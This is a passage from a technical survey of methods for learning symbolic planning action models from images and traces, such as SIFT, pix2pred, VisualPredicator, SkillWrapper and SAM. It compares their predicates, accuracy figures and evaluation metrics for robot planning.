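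These gaps probably also make the bits harder to understand. A person could describe the table with 35 facts, one for each object in each place, and picking up an object would change only one of them. The learned model also has 35 bits, but picking up the banana from place 1 changes five of them, making b18 and b19 true and b3, b4 and b5 false. Picking it up from place 3 makes four bits true and none false. The simpler description would do worse on the solver's second criterion, because it would allow every physically possible action, including those missing from the data.

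In the blocks setting, a patient reader can decode some of the model. The action pick7 requires only that b8 be true, and makes it false. Following the actions through the 16 states shows that b8 is true only when all three blocks are in one particular stack. None of the nine bits on its own means "the gripper is empty", and pick7 doesn't require an empty gripper as a separate condition, because the gripper can't be holding a block when all three are in the stack. If there were a fourth block, the gripper could be holding that one.

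### Two ways the plans fail

The model for the simulated table reproduces every recorded transition, yet some of its longer plans don't reach the goal. A plan can use an action in a state where nobody recorded it, and fitting the recorded data doesn't establish what happens there. A longer plan has more steps at which this can occur. The nine unrecorded actions the model allows can't be the whole explanation, since the model for the real table allows 13 and solved every problem. Part of the shortfall may also come from the test, which checks plans against a graph of the recorded part of the setting and would therefore fail a plan that takes a workable shortcut outside it.

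Ajith and Chamzas found a different failure when they had a simulated robot arm carry out the plans. The arm sometimes dropped or misplaced objects. If this left the objects in one of the 101 known states, the classifier could identify that state from a new image and the program could plan again. The classifier was always right on such images, and still 99.7 per cent accurate after they added errors to the arm's position estimates and shifted the camera. But when an object landed between two places, the system never recovered. The classifier must output 35 true-or-false values, and no combination of them represents a mug halfway between places 2 and 3. A builder could add a check that stops the robot when the values match none of the known states, but it would miss a misplaced mug if the classifier's output matched a known state.

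### Finding lifted predicates in a state graph

Latplan and STRIPS-WM both learn propositional models, but other researchers have shown that a problem's structure can reveal lifted predicates, even without images or state descriptions.

In 2020, Blai Bonet and Hector Geffner started from a graph of all the states of a small problem. The states are unlabelled points, and the arrows between them are labelled only with action names. Their solver looks for the simplest set of objects, predicates and schemas that would produce a graph of exactly the same shape. This works because few candidate sets can account for every arrow with only a few short schemas. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2025), in *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone*, report that this approach can't handle more than a few hundred states. Blocksworld has 866 states with only five blocks.

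### How SIFT tests a possible predicate

SIFT, which Gösgens and colleagues introduce in the same paper, can work from action sequences instead of a graph. It treats a predicate as a list of the actions that change it and the slots its objects fill in them. For example, holding(x) is the predicate that changes for the object in the first slot of pick or drop. SIFT tests each possible list against the recorded actions.

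The test relies on the assumption, which NeSyAM shares, that every effect changes something. If two actions change the same fact and nothing in between changes it, one must make it true and the other must make it false. Take this sequence from a delivery domain, in which an agent carries a parcel P between cells X and Y:

pick(P, X), move(X, Y), drop(P, Y), pick(P, Y)

Suppose first that only pick and drop change some fact about a parcel. For P, the relevant actions are pick, drop and pick. If pick makes the fact true and drop makes it false, the values alternate correctly, so SIFT keeps this predicate, which corresponds to "holding".

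Now suppose that a fact about a parcel changes only with pick. For P, the relevant actions are two picks in a row. If the first makes the fact true, the second would have to make it false. The same action can't have opposite effects, so SIFT rejects this predicate.

A short sequence can also fail to rule out a false predicate. Suppose a predicate about a cell changes only when the agent leaves that cell. The agent leaves X only once here, so the sequence doesn't contradict the predicate. If the agent later returned to X and left again, the sequence would contain two departures with no opposite change between them, which would rule out the predicate.

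After finding the predicates, SIFT works out their values throughout the sequence. If a fact has the same value every time an action happens, SIFT makes it a precondition of that action. The method can't tell a predicate from its opposite, so it may learn "not holding" instead of "holding", but the two versions make the same predictions.

The number of possible lists could be enormous, but SIFT reduces it by sorting objects into types according to the slots they appear in. In Gripper, this cuts the number of candidate two-slot predicates from 16,383 to 12. In the four-action version of Blocksworld, SIFT tested 93 candidates and kept nine, although the hidden model has only five predicates. The extras are correct but redundant. One, for example, records that two blocks are in direct contact but not which is on top.

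SIFT failed on plain action sequences in two domains, Sokoban and Grid, because of limits in the data. In Sokoban, random play soon gets stuck because the player can push boxes but not pull them. After Gösgens and colleagues added a pulling action, SIFT passed every test. In Grid, an agent opens locked cells with keys. Each lock opens only once in a sequence, so the data can't show that opening it from another side would have led to the same state.

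### Feeding SIFT from images

SIFT needs a complete list of the objects each action affects, which a camera doesn't supply. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) introduces a related algorithm, SYNTH, that can fill in missing objects if it has the facts that hold in each state. For "up" in the sliding-tile puzzle, SYNTH looks for a description that always fits exactly one object, such as the tile next to the empty cell in the relevant direction, and adds that object to the action.

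Maiworm (2026), in *From pixels to plans*, a bachelor thesis at RWTH Aachen University, combined the two algorithms with image processing. The input is a sequence of images of a grid, with the name of the action between each pair. The program works in four stages:

1. A network pretrained on ordinary photographs highlights the parts of each image that stand out, and the program draws a box around each object.
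2. The program follows each object from image to image by its position and appearance.
3. SYNTH uses the objects' positions and the layout of the grid to add the missing objects to each action.
4. SIFT learns the predicates and schemas from the completed actions.

This worked in a delivery domain with a five-by-five grid. From one sequence of 1,000 images, SIFT found five predicates that together matched all the changing facts in the handwritten model, and its schemas had the same effects as the handwritten ones. Maiworm added cell adjacency by hand. On three planning problems, plans from the learned model were as long as those from the handwritten one, at 29, 37 and 32 actions. But some valid plans were impossible in the learned model because its initial state lacked facts they needed.

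With several trucks, SYNTH could not always tell which parcel a truck was unloading, because the facts gave only the positions of visible objects and a loaded parcel is no longer visible as a separate object. Maiworm therefore restricted the domain to one truck.

In Blocksworld, SIFT did not produce a complete model, which Maiworm attributes to the number of possible predicates. SYNTH correctly identified the blocks involved in each action, but it also added irrelevant objects. In pickup, for example, it included three empty cells above the gripper because the available facts identified them uniquely. This gave the action seven slots, and since SIFT considers combinations of slots, each unnecessary slot adds many candidate predicates. SIFT's earlier success in Blocksworld came from records that named only the relevant objects.

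The thesis also tested each stage separately, replacing wrong outputs from earlier stages with correct ones where possible. In Blocksworld, about 17 per cent of the objects the program detected were not real, so the tracking stage was given the true positions instead. This is a reasonable way to locate problems, but it doesn't show how the whole system would perform with its own errors. The published version of SIFT is particularly vulnerable to such errors, because one misidentified object can create an apparent contradiction and eliminate a correct predicate. Gösgens and colleagues suggest rejecting a predicate only after several contradictions, but they did not test this.

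### Less supervision, but no names

These methods differ in how much they need and in how much a person can recover from the result:

| Method | Training input | Applies to new objects | What a reader can learn about a predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latplan | Pairs of images | No | Which images make it true |
| STRIPS-WM | Pairs of images with action numbers | No | Which images make it true, and which known actions change it |
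| SIFT | Actions with all their objects | Yes | Which named actions change it, and for which objects |

SIFT's predicates are the easiest to interpret. If a predicate becomes true for whatever an agent picks up and false for whatever it drops, a reader can call it "holding" with some confidence. But this interpretation depends on action names that people supplied and on a record of the objects, which is hard to get from images.

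For Latplan and STRIPS-WM, a person could sort images by the value of a bit and look for what the images in each group have in common. This might work for b8 in the blocks model. It is much less promising for the dinner table, where a single bit need not match any simple fact. The person might then have to label images with the facts of interest and find which combinations of bits correspond to them. That would bring back much of the labelling the method was meant to avoid.

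Unnamed predicates also make it harder to tell the robot what to do. Both methods take an image as the goal, so a user who wants the mug moved off place 3, and doesn't mind where it goes, has to provide an image of one acceptable arrangement of all the objects. Nor can anyone write a rule such as "never pick up the mug while the banana is in place 1" in terms of b3 and b29 without first working out what those bits mean. One way to avoid these problems is to have a pretrained vision-language model propose predicates that already have names.

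## Getting named predicates from vision-language models

A vision-language model, such as GPT-4o or Gemini, is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers train these models on huge collections of images and text, so a model can answer questions about a kitchen table that appeared nowhere in its training data.

Given a few images of a task, a vision-language model can propose predicates with English names, such as NoObjectsOnTop(table). It can also judge whether each predicate is true in a new image, which ROSAME-I has to train a classifier to do. A builder then doesn't have to list every predicate or label hundreds of states, and doesn't end up with bits that have uninformative names like z36. However, the model proposes far too many predicates and misjudges whether some of them are true.

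### From demonstrations to candidate predicates

In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe a method called pix2pred, which they tested in simulation and on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot with an arm. Spot already has a set of skills, ready-made movements such as picking up an object or wiping a table, but it lacks an action model for them.

Training starts from a few successful demonstrations, such as the six a person gave for a task called Cleanup. In four, the person takes an object off a table, picks up an eraser and wipes the table. In the other two, they tip an object out of a narrow bin and put it in another bin. Each demonstration contains images from before and after every action, the names of the skills and objects, and a short description of each object. People also supply a few initial predicates, including the ones that describe the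 goals.

The program gives the vision-language model all the images from a demonstration and prompts it to list every fact that might matter, along with synonyms and opposites. For a burger-making task, these include cooked(patty1), grilled(patty1), prepared(patty1) and raw(patty1). The program discards answers that mention unknown objects, replaces object names with variables and deletes duplicates. In most test domains, the model proposed more than 100 different predicates. Synonyms help because the model may identify "cooked" reliably but not "prepared", and later steps can drop a bad predicate but can't add a missing one.

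The model then labels every candidate in every image as true, false or unknown, and the program treats "unknown" as false. From the second image on, the prompt also includes the previous image, the previous answers and the action in between. This context helps with ambiguous images, but it lets a wrong answer carry over to the next image. The program therefore prompts the model to recheck its answers during training.

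### Why the full set fails

Once every fact has a truth value, the program groups the recorded uses of each skill according to which facts changed. Each group becomes an action schema. Its effects are those changes, and its preconditions are the facts that were true before every use in the group.

Misjudged facts break up these groups. With 100 facts, one action involves 200 judgements, 100 before it and 100 after. If each judgement is right 98 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent. Nearly every action would then seem to change something it didn't, and actions that belong in one group would end up in many. With six facts, the chance that all 12 judgements are right is 0.98¹², or about 78 per cent.

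Even perfect judgements would leave too many preconditions, because there are so few demonstrations. Suppose a skill occurs four times and an irrelevant fact is true half the time. The chance that the fact is true on all four occasions is 1 in 16, so 100 such facts would produce about six false preconditions. When Athalye and colleagues used all the candidates, the method failed completely.

### Selecting predicates by planning performance

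Pix2pred instead builds a small set, one predicate at a time. It tries adding each candidate, learns schemas with the enlarged set and scores the result. It keeps the best candidate and repeats until the improvement falls below a threshold. According to *ExoPredicator* (2025), which uses a similar score, a set does well if planning with it takes little computation and produces plans like the successful demonstrations.

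This score filters out unreliable predicates without human labels for the images. If the model evaluates a predicate inconsistently, the resulting schemas are fragmented and make it harder to reproduce the demonstrations, so the program may select a synonym that the model evaluates more consistently. In the burger domain, the program chose "cooked" from a group that also included "grilling", "raw" and "cool".

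Two further rules limit the effect of the remaining errors. In the simulated tasks, the program treats a fact as a precondition if it is true in at least 80 per cent of a group's examples, and deletes any schema that covers less than 5 per cent of a skill's uses. For the real robot, the thresholds are 100 and 40 per cent.

Athalye and colleagues also tried having the vision-language model itself choose the small set of predicates. It picked useful predicates such as Cooked and Chopped, but also redundant ones such as Raw and Whole, and the resulting models solved fewer problems.

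Selection can be very slow, and its results depend heavily on the settings. Because it adds one predicate at a time, it may miss two that are useful only together. It also doesn't remove every accidental precondition. In a juice-making task, for example, the learned schema for putting a cup under the waste outlet requires the cup to be plastic.

The score also rewards planning performance rather than readability. In simulation, the candidates include numerical tests on object measurements as well as visual predicates. In a kettle-boiling task, the only predicate selected tested whether a burner's z value exceeded 1.59, which in effect recorded that the knob was on.

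### Planning for a new goal

The Cleanup model has five schemas. The one for wiping is short:

```
wipe(robot, object, table)
  preconditions: Holding(robot, object), IsEraser(object),
                 NoObjectsOnTop(table)
  add effect:    WipedOfMarkerScribbles(table)
```

In one test, the eraser starts in a narrow bin, and the goal is to wipe the table and return the eraser to the bin. No demonstration shows this sequence. The vision-language model judges which facts are true at the start, and an ordinary planner then searches for a plan. If the table is already clear, four actions are enough: tip out the bin, pick up the eraser from the floor, wipe the table and put the eraser back.

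A reader can also spot a mistake in this model. The schema for picking an object up from a table always adds NoObjectsOnTop(table). That fits demonstrations with one object on the table, but with two objects the model wrongly predicts that removing one clears the table. A robot that replans from new images after each action could recover, but one that follows its original plan might start wiping around the second object.

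### How well pix2pred did

On the real robot, Athalye and colleagues compared pix2pred with ViLa, which prompts a vision-language model for a plan directly. They gave ViLa the same demonstrations. Each cell below shows how many correct plans each method produced from three starting states, with pix2pred first.

| What is new in the test | Cleanup, 6 demonstrations | Juice, 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
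| Different objects | 3 / 3 | 2 / 0 |
| Different room | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 |
| More objects | 3 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| First new goal | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Second new goal | 3 / 3 | 1 / 0 |
| Total, of 15 | 15 / 11 | 10 / 5 |

Pix2pred did better overall, though each test had only three trials. The eraser-in-the-bin problem is the second new goal in Cleanup, and ViLa solved it every time too. A trial counted as a success if the plan was correct, even if the robot couldn't carry it out.

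The simulated tests used 3 demonstrations for boiling a kettle, 5 for making coffee and 12 for each of three burger tasks. Pix2pred beat the earlier methods on four of these five tasks. ViLa did about as well on the kettle, which takes only two actions, but much worse on burger problems that take 15 or more. About half of the burger tests started with the robot already holding something, which never happened in the demonstrations. In those tests, ViLa tried to pick up another object without putting down the first. Pix2pred had learned a predicate for an empty hand, so its planner put the first object down.

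All of pix2pred's failures on the real robot came from misjudging facts during the test, not from the schemas. The vision-language model could not tell whether a cup was under the right outlet of the juicer, whatever the predicate was called, so the researchers marked and labelled the two areas on the table. Spot's cameras can't see its gripper, so people also had to supply the predicates for holding an object and having an empty hand.

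### VisualPredicator: predicates as short programs

Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *VisualPredicator*, let a vision-language model write each predicate as a short Python program. The program can use the robot's sensors, ask the vision-language model about part of an image, or do both. In simplified form, one learned predicate works like this:

```
Holding(robot, block):
  if the robot's fingers are open, return false
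  crop the image to the robot and the block
  ask the model whether the robot is holding the block
```

The sensor check decides the easy cases, so the vision-language model has fewer to get wrong. Other predicates need no image because they use the values of existing predicates. For example, one counts the blocks on each side of a balance and compares the totals, which would be awkward to ask about in a single visual question.

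VisualPredicator learns by trial and error instead of from demonstrations. It starts with the robot's skills, the predicates that describe the goals and schemas that are mostly empty. It then repeats these steps:

1. The planner makes plans for the training tasks, and the robot tries them. The program records which skills succeed and which fail.
2. If the results stop improving, the vision-language model proposes new predicates. It may compare states where a skill succeeded with states where it failed, compare images from before and after a success, or build on existing predicates.
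3. The program selects a small set that separates the recorded successes from the failures. Once it has enough successful plans, it switches to a planning score like the one in pix2pred.
4. It learns new schemas, preferring the fewest preconditions that still rule out the failures.

Unlike ROSAME, VisualPredicator can prefer fewer preconditions because it also records failures. Suppose a robot has only poured coffee just after taking the jug from the machine. A learner that keeps every shared fact might require the jug to be in the machine, and would then put it back before filling each new cup. VisualPredicator needs only the precondition that the jug contains coffee, since that is enough to distinguish pouring coffee from pouring nothing. In one coffee-making run, its failed plans fell from 800 to zero after eight rounds, and it selected 9 predicates from 46 candidates.

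Liang and colleagues tested the method in five simulated domains, on problems with more objects than the training tasks had. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over five runs. "Sensor data only" means the predicates could use object measurements but not visual questions or other predicates.

| Domain | VisualPredicator | Sensor data only | No new predicates | Written by hand |
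|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering targets with blocks | 100.0 | 100.0 | 68.0 | 100.0 |
| Building towers | 96.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 | 94.0 |
| Covering targets, some blocks too heavy | 97.0 | 46.0 | 36.7 | 100.0 |
| Making coffee | 65.3 | 68.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| Balancing blocks | 100.0 | 20.0 | 25.3 | 100.0 |

The invented predicates nearly matched the handwritten ones in four domains. In the coffee domain they did much worse, and visual questions brought no improvement over sensor data.

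### SkillWrapper: choosing what to try next

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts with even less information. It has the robot's skills, a list of objects with their types, and a signal for whether each attempt succeeded. It has no initial predicates, goals or demonstrations, so it must also decide which actions would be informative.

The vision-language model suggests several sequences of skills, and the program gives each one two scores. The first measures how close the predicted share of successes is to a target:

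balance = −|predicted success rate − target rate|

If the target is 0.5 and the current model predicts three successes in four actions, the score is −0.25. A mixture of successes and failures helps reveal preconditions. The second score, coverage, favours pairs of consecutive skills that the robot has rarely tried. It is the increase in the entropy of the recorded pairs, where entropy measures how evenly the pairs are spread. The program drops any sequence that another matches or beats on both scores, and picks one of the rest at random.

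SkillWrapper prompts a vision-language model for a new predicate only when the existing ones can't explain what happened. Suppose the robot picks up one burger patty but fails to pick up another because lettuce is on top of it. If the current model predicts success both times, the program gives the two cases to the vision-language model and prompts it for a predicate that separates them. The answer might be top_surface_clear(x), a predicate SkillWrapper learned in a simulated kitchen. The program also requests a new predicate when a success and a failure seem to change the same facts. It keeps a proposed predicate only if that predicate scores well enough on all the data so far.

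Once the program has resolved every such conflict, its model fits all the recorded successes and failures. Yang and colleagues also prove that the model's average error approaches zero as the robot collects more data, but they assume that the vision-language model judges every fact correctly.

The researchers tested SkillWrapper with GPT-5 on 50 problems in the simulated kitchen. The easy problems need at most 7 actions and the hard ones at most 15. The last column gives the share of impossible problems for which a method correctly found no plan. All figures are percentages.

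| Method | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model written by an expert | 81.0 | 58.1 | 100 |
| SkillWrapper | 74.0 | 40.0 | 100 |
| SkillWrapper without the two scores | 76.0 | 24.0 | 80 |
| The simulator's own predicates | 79.0 | 22.0 | 42 |
| ViLa | 46.0 | 13.9 | 20 |
| Predicates invented in batches | 23.3 | 1.7 | 63.3 |
| Random actions | 4.0 | 0 | 100 |

Random exploration scored 100 per cent on the impossible problems only because its model was too incomplete to find plans for almost anything. The version with the simulator's own eight predicates always had their true values, and those predicates describe every state completely. But none of them means "nothing is on top of this object", so the learned schemas could not include that as a precondition, and the planner tried to pull objects out from the bottom of a stack.

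Inventing predicates in batches is the closest of these methods to pix2pred, but it leaves out pix2pred's selection step. It kept adding predicates, and its schemas ended up with too many preconditions. SkillWrapper sometimes had the same problem. In one case, a single unnecessary predicate about the cutting board split the data into groups too small to rule out false preconditions.

On a real one-armed robot, SkillWrapper solved about 77 per cent of problems in the kinds of scene it had trained on, while the expert's model solved 67 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model may interpret its own predicates better than those a person wrote. But SkillWrapper proposed plans for a third of the impossible problems.

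### How often the judgements are wrong

Yang and colleagues checked the judgements by hand. For each image, a predicate counted as correct only if the vision-language model judged it correctly for every relevant object. Average accuracy was 86.7 per cent for the one-armed robot and 98.5 per cent for a two-armed robot that spread peanut butter. The errors were concentrated in a few predicates:

| Setting | Least accurate predicates | All others |
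|---|---|---|
| One arm, main test | gripper_empty and holding, 60% | 100% |
| One arm, more distant camera | gripper_empty and holding, 80%; mug_full, 90% | 100% |
| Two arms, main test | Coated (peanut butter on the knife), 88.3% | 96.7–100% |
| Two arms, heavy shadows | InContainer, 73.3%; two predicates for the right gripper, 80%; SpreadOn, 86.7% | 100% |

Despite the average of 86.7 per cent, about 40 per cent of the images in the main one-armed test had at least one wrong fact, because errors in gripper_empty and holding nearly always occurred together. These errors caused all the planning failures the team examined in that test. The source was a single object, a sponge that the model struggled to see, possibly because its colour was too close to the background.

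Liang and colleagues don't give error rates, but they report some predicates that the model couldn't evaluate accurately enough to use. It couldn't reliably distinguish wooden blocks from metal ones, so they used colours to mark which blocks were heavy. Black and white didn't work, but red and green did. The model also couldn't detect whether a jug contained coffee, so they supplied that predicate themselves.

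The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. A builder should still measure accuracy with the camera and objects the system will use. Labelling a few dozen images by hand is enough to find the predicates the model gets wrong most often and to estimate how many images it labels without error. The hand labels also give an early check on whether the model uses a predicate in its ordinary English sense, which the predicate's name doesn't guarantee.

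### When to use each approach

A vision-language model is a good choice when there are only a few recordings, the objects are familiar, and nobody has settled on a list of predicates. It is also useful when the objects or the room will change, because the model can answer the same question about a new mug or table without retraining. Pix2pred suits cases where a person can demonstrate the task but a failed attempt would cause damage. If the robot can fail safely, VisualPredicator and SkillWrapper can learn from failures, which provide better evidence about preconditions. Athalye and colleagues suggest learning a first model from demonstrations, then refining it through trial and error.

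A trained classifier is the better choice when the predicates are known, images are plentiful and the scenes stay similar. It can learn distinctions that a general model misses, and it can run quickly on a local computer. If objects are often hidden, NeSyAM is a better starting point than pix2pred, which assumes that every object is visible in every state.

A builder could also use a vision-language model to propose the predicates and label the final state of each trace, then train ROSAME-I on the remaining images. None of these teams tested that combination. These labels would suit ROSAME-I better than the solver-based method, which has to treat every label as correct. But the new classifier would still learn any mistake the vision-language model makes consistently, such as always missing the sponge.

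## Testing a learned model, and what the data cannot settle

In 2025, Stern and colleagues noted that researchers had no standard metrics or benchmarks for learned action models. Teams therefore report different measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Comparing the schemas with a reference model

The most direct test of a learned model is to count the roles that differ from a human-written model. Someone working in a new domain has no human-written model to compare against, so the count shows how well a learning method works on known problems, but not whether their own model is right.

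When nobody records the actions, swapped names also don't count as errors. The Blocksworld model that Xi and colleagues published in 2026 has no errors by this count, even though its pickup(a) does what putdown should do: it requires holding(a) and makes arm-empty, clear(a) and on-table(a) true. Its putdown does the reverse, and its unstack(a, b) takes b off a. If a robot ran its own pickup command whenever a plan contained "pickup", it would do the opposite of what the planner intended. Someone has to correct the names before using the model, which takes only one recorded example of each action.

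The choice of pairs to count also matters. Across the six test sets that Kikaj and colleagues used, a model that answered "not involved" every time would get 101 of the 191 roles right without finding any preconditions or effects. With random regions of the images hidden, ROSAME-I averaged 107.67 correct roles, although it had found 61 of the 90 real ones. Counting only the real roles ignores every false precondition and false effect, so a builder needs both scores.

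*Precision* and *recall* separate the two kinds of mistake. For preconditions, precision is the share of learned preconditions that are real, and recall is the share of real preconditions that the learner found. Low precision suggests that the model forbids actions that are possible, and low recall suggests that it allows actions that are not. *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning* (2019) introduced these measures for action models, but warned that comparing a learned model with a reference model is tricky when the learner can give the actions different meanings.

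Even with the right names, two models can differ in their text and still behave the same way, so *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) also measures semantic precision and recall, which compare what the models allow in a sample of states. Precision is the share of actions allowed by the learned model that are really possible, and recall is the share of possible actions that it allows. The sample must include impossible actions, or a model with no preconditions would get a perfect score. In the paper's tests, 25 per cent of the random actions were impossible.

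### From single facts to whole states

A classifier's accuracy per proposition says little about how often it reads a whole state correctly. In grid Blocksworld, the 2026 classifier got 97.81 per cent of propositions right. If errors are independent, the chance that all 36 propositions in a state are right is

0.9781³⁶ ≈ 0.45

so the classifier would misread more than half of all states. The same calculation for the other test sets gives:

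| Test set | Propositions | Accuracy per proposition | Whole states correct, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, grid | 36 | 97.81% | 45% |
| Blocksworld, drawn | 36 | 99.29% | 77% |
| Gripper | 28 | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics | 72 | 99.89% | 92% |
| Towers of Hanoi | 55 | 98.55% | 45% |
| 8-puzzle | 153 | 99.77% | 70% |

Errors are probably not independent. If the classifier puts block A on C when A is really on B, it gets on(A, B), on(A, C), clear(B) and clear(C) wrong together. If every misread state had four errors like this, about 80 per cent of the grid Blocksworld states would be correct, compared with 21 per cent if every misread state had only one. A planner starts from a whole state, so a builder should count correct states directly.

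The test images also need to show states the classifier has not seen. The random walks that Xi and colleagues used in 2026 revisit the same states many times. The 1,800 training traces for Blocksworld contain 7,200 states, but only 866 different states exist, so each appears about eight times on average. Most test images therefore show a familiar state in new handwriting or at a new position. In Towers of Hanoi, the training traces contain 10,800 states, but four discs on three pegs have only 81 valid arrangements. The 8-puzzle result is better evidence that a classifier can read new states, because its training traces cover at most 6 per cent of the 181,440 reachable arrangements. In the smaller domains, a builder could test this by keeping every image of some states out of the training set.

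### Running the plans

Another way to test a learned model is to give it to a planner and carry out the plans in the real environment or a trusted simulator. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025), which extracts STRIPS models from a neural network, describes two main kinds of failure. A plan may contain an impossible action, which means the model allows something it should forbid. Or the planner may find no plan for a solvable problem, usually because the model forbids something possible. With one extracted model, the planner found correct plans for 65 per cent of problems, impossible plans for 2 per cent and no plan for 34 per cent, so the model's main fault was being too restrictive.

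This test doesn't need a reference model, but it checks only the actions that the plans use, in the states where they use them. A model can pass every test and still contain a precondition that matters only in states no test problem reaches.

### What a successful action leaves open

Suppose that a learner sees every fact correctly before and after a successful action. Under the usual assumptions, each combination of values rules out some of the four roles:

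| Before | After | Roles still possible |
|---|---|---|
| False | True | Add effect |
| True | False | Precondition that the action deletes |
| False | False | Not involved |
| True | True | Not involved, prevail condition or add effect |

If the learner assumes that an action never adds a fact that is already true, as NeSyAM does, "add effect" is ruled out in the last row. The fact may still be necessary for the action, or it may just happen to be true each time. One successful use when the fact is false would show that it isn't necessary, but if the fact is true before and after every recorded use, no number of successes can show which explanation is right.

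Towers of Hanoi has both kinds of fact. Its only schema is move(disc, from, to), where "from" and "to" are each a disc or a peg. The predicate smaller(x, y) has a confusing order and means that y is smaller than x. In the model that Xi and colleagues published in 2024, ROSAME-I had learned five preconditions:

```
move(disc, from, to)
  preconditions:  on(disc, from), clear(disc), clear(to),
                  smaller(to, disc), smaller(from, disc)
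  add effects:    on(disc, to), clear(from)
  delete effects: on(disc, from), clear(to)
```

The human-written model has only the first four. The extra one, smaller(from, disc), requires the disc to sit on something larger than itself before it moves.

Legal moves settle 12 of the schema's 15 candidate pairs. Four facts change with every move, and eight are false before at least some moves. The other three, clear(disc), smaller(to, disc) and smaller(from, disc), are true before and after every legal move. The rules require the first two but not the third, and the traces cannot show this difference.

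### A safety check or an obstacle

Xi and colleagues argue that the extra precondition is harmless, because every disc in a valid state already sits on something larger. They add that it might improve on the human model by acting as a safety check if a problem starts from an invalid state.

The learned preconditions have a precision of 80 per cent when compared with the human-written text. But on valid states the two models allow exactly the same moves, so semantic precision and recall are both 100 per cent.

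Suppose someone has left disc 3 on top of disc 1, the smallest disc, and peg C is empty. The human-written model allows the arm to move disc 3 to peg C, which would correct the mistake. The learned model forbids this move because disc 3 isn't sitting on something larger, so a planner using it will find no plan if the goal requires moving disc 1. Which model is better depends on whether the operator would prefer the arm to stop or to correct the mistake.

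The four extra preconditions in ROSAME-I's 8-puzzle model are harmless because they restate in reverse how two positions relate, so they are true whenever the real preconditions are. In other domains, an extra precondition can do harm. If a door was closed every time a stop button was used in the recorded data, a learner might make the closed door a precondition for using the button. The planner could then never use the button with the door open, which may be when it matters most.

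### Choosing a default

ROSAME's bias loss resolves the ambiguity by treating an undecided fact as a precondition. In Towers of Hanoi, this gets two of the three undecided facts right. Kikaj and colleagues suggest that future work could prefer "not involved" instead. Here, that would remove the false precondition but also both real ones, and the resulting model would allow a large disc on a small one and let the arm pull discs out from under others. Either default can be wrong. A false precondition can block a useful plan, while a missing one can produce a plan that fails.

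NeSyAM has no default because Kikaj and colleagues wanted it to rely only on evidence from the traces. They attribute its false preconditions to the ambiguity of successful traces, but that can't explain its results in Blocksworld. For each of the eight "not involved" pairs in that domain, the fact is false before and after some successful actions. For example, on-table(y) is false in stack(x, y) whenever y sits on another block. Correct readings of the images would therefore settle all eight pairs. With complete images, ROSAME-I got all eight right, while NeSyAM averaged 1.33. The more likely cause is NeSyAM's transition rule, which doesn't count false facts as evidence against preconditions.

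A failed action shows that at least one of its preconditions was false, which a successful action can't show. STRIPS-WM instead uses actions missing from its recorded graph, which are weaker evidence. Ajith and Chamzas acknowledge that their guarantees cover only agreement with that graph and do not establish that the missing actions are physically impossible.

### A model whose plans always work

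With perfect symbolic data, a cautious default can provide a guarantee. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, present an algorithm called SAM learning, short for Safe Action Model learning. For each schema, it works as follows:

1. Start with every candidate fact, and the opposite of every candidate fact, as a precondition, and with no effects.
2. For each recorded use of the action, remove any precondition that wasn't satisfied beforehand.
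3. Add an effect for each fact that changed.

Juba and colleagues prove that the learned model is safe, meaning that any action it allows is possible and leads to the predicted state. Any plan made with the model will therefore work.

The proof has two parts. First, SAM never removes a real precondition, because it removes a condition only after the action has succeeded without it. Second, SAM can miss a real effect, but this doesn't change the learned model's predictions. It misses an effect only if that effect was already true before every recorded use of the action. The effect then stays on the list of preconditions, so the model allows the action only when the effect is already true.

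This holds even after a single trace, but a model learned from little data may be too restrictive to solve much. Juba and colleagues calculate how many traces are enough to limit that problem:

m ≥ (1/ε) × (2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of traces and N is the number of schema-predicate pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model will fail on at most a fraction ε of new problems drawn from the same distribution as the training problems. Blocksworld has 32 schema-predicate pairs by this paper's count, so setting both ε and δ to 0.05 gives 1,467 traces, however many blocks there are.

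That is a worst-case figure, and in practice far fewer were enough. SAM needed one trace in 11 of the 12 test domains and two in the other. For Blocksworld, it needed 13 transitions with seven blocks and 42 with fourteen. According to the paper, SAM recovered the real model every time, including in Towers of Hanoi. But SAM can't remove the precondition smaller(from, disc), because it is true before every legal move, so the comparison presumably ignored preconditions that are true in every valid state.

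*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) extends the approach to actions whose effects depend on the state. A safe model's semantic precision is always 100 per cent, so the paper reports only the recall of the model's preconditions, which is the share of possible actions that the model allows.

### Bounds on both sides

SAM returns the most cautious model that fits the data. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) presents VSLAM, an algorithm that tracks every model that fits by storing the most cautious and the most permissive. VSLAM also learns from failed attempts.

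Write s for the state before a successful use of an action and s′ for the state after it, with each state listing both what is true and what is false. The most cautious preconditions are those satisfied in every s:

Pre = ⋂ s

The effects must include everything that changed in any use, and can include only what was true after every use:

⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ Eff ⊆ ⋂ s′

The most permissive model starts with no preconditions and gains them only from failures. Suppose an attempt to move disc 2 onto the smaller disc 1 fails. If only positive preconditions are considered, as in ROSAME, smaller(to, disc) is the only candidate that was false, so it must be a real precondition. If two candidates had been false, the failure would show only that at least one was necessary, and VSLAM would keep both possibilities.

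A plan made with the cautious model will work. If the permissive model has no plan, the problem has no solution. If only the permissive model has a plan, that plan might not work, and the preconditions on which the two models differ are the ones to investigate. When the two models are identical, the algorithm has found the true model. Neither SAM nor ROSAME gives the builder this information, because each returns a single model without marking which preconditions are only defaults.

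Aineto and Scala tested both models in four domains. The permissive model was generally more accurate at first, but the cautious one overtook it as the data grew, so there is reason to keep both.

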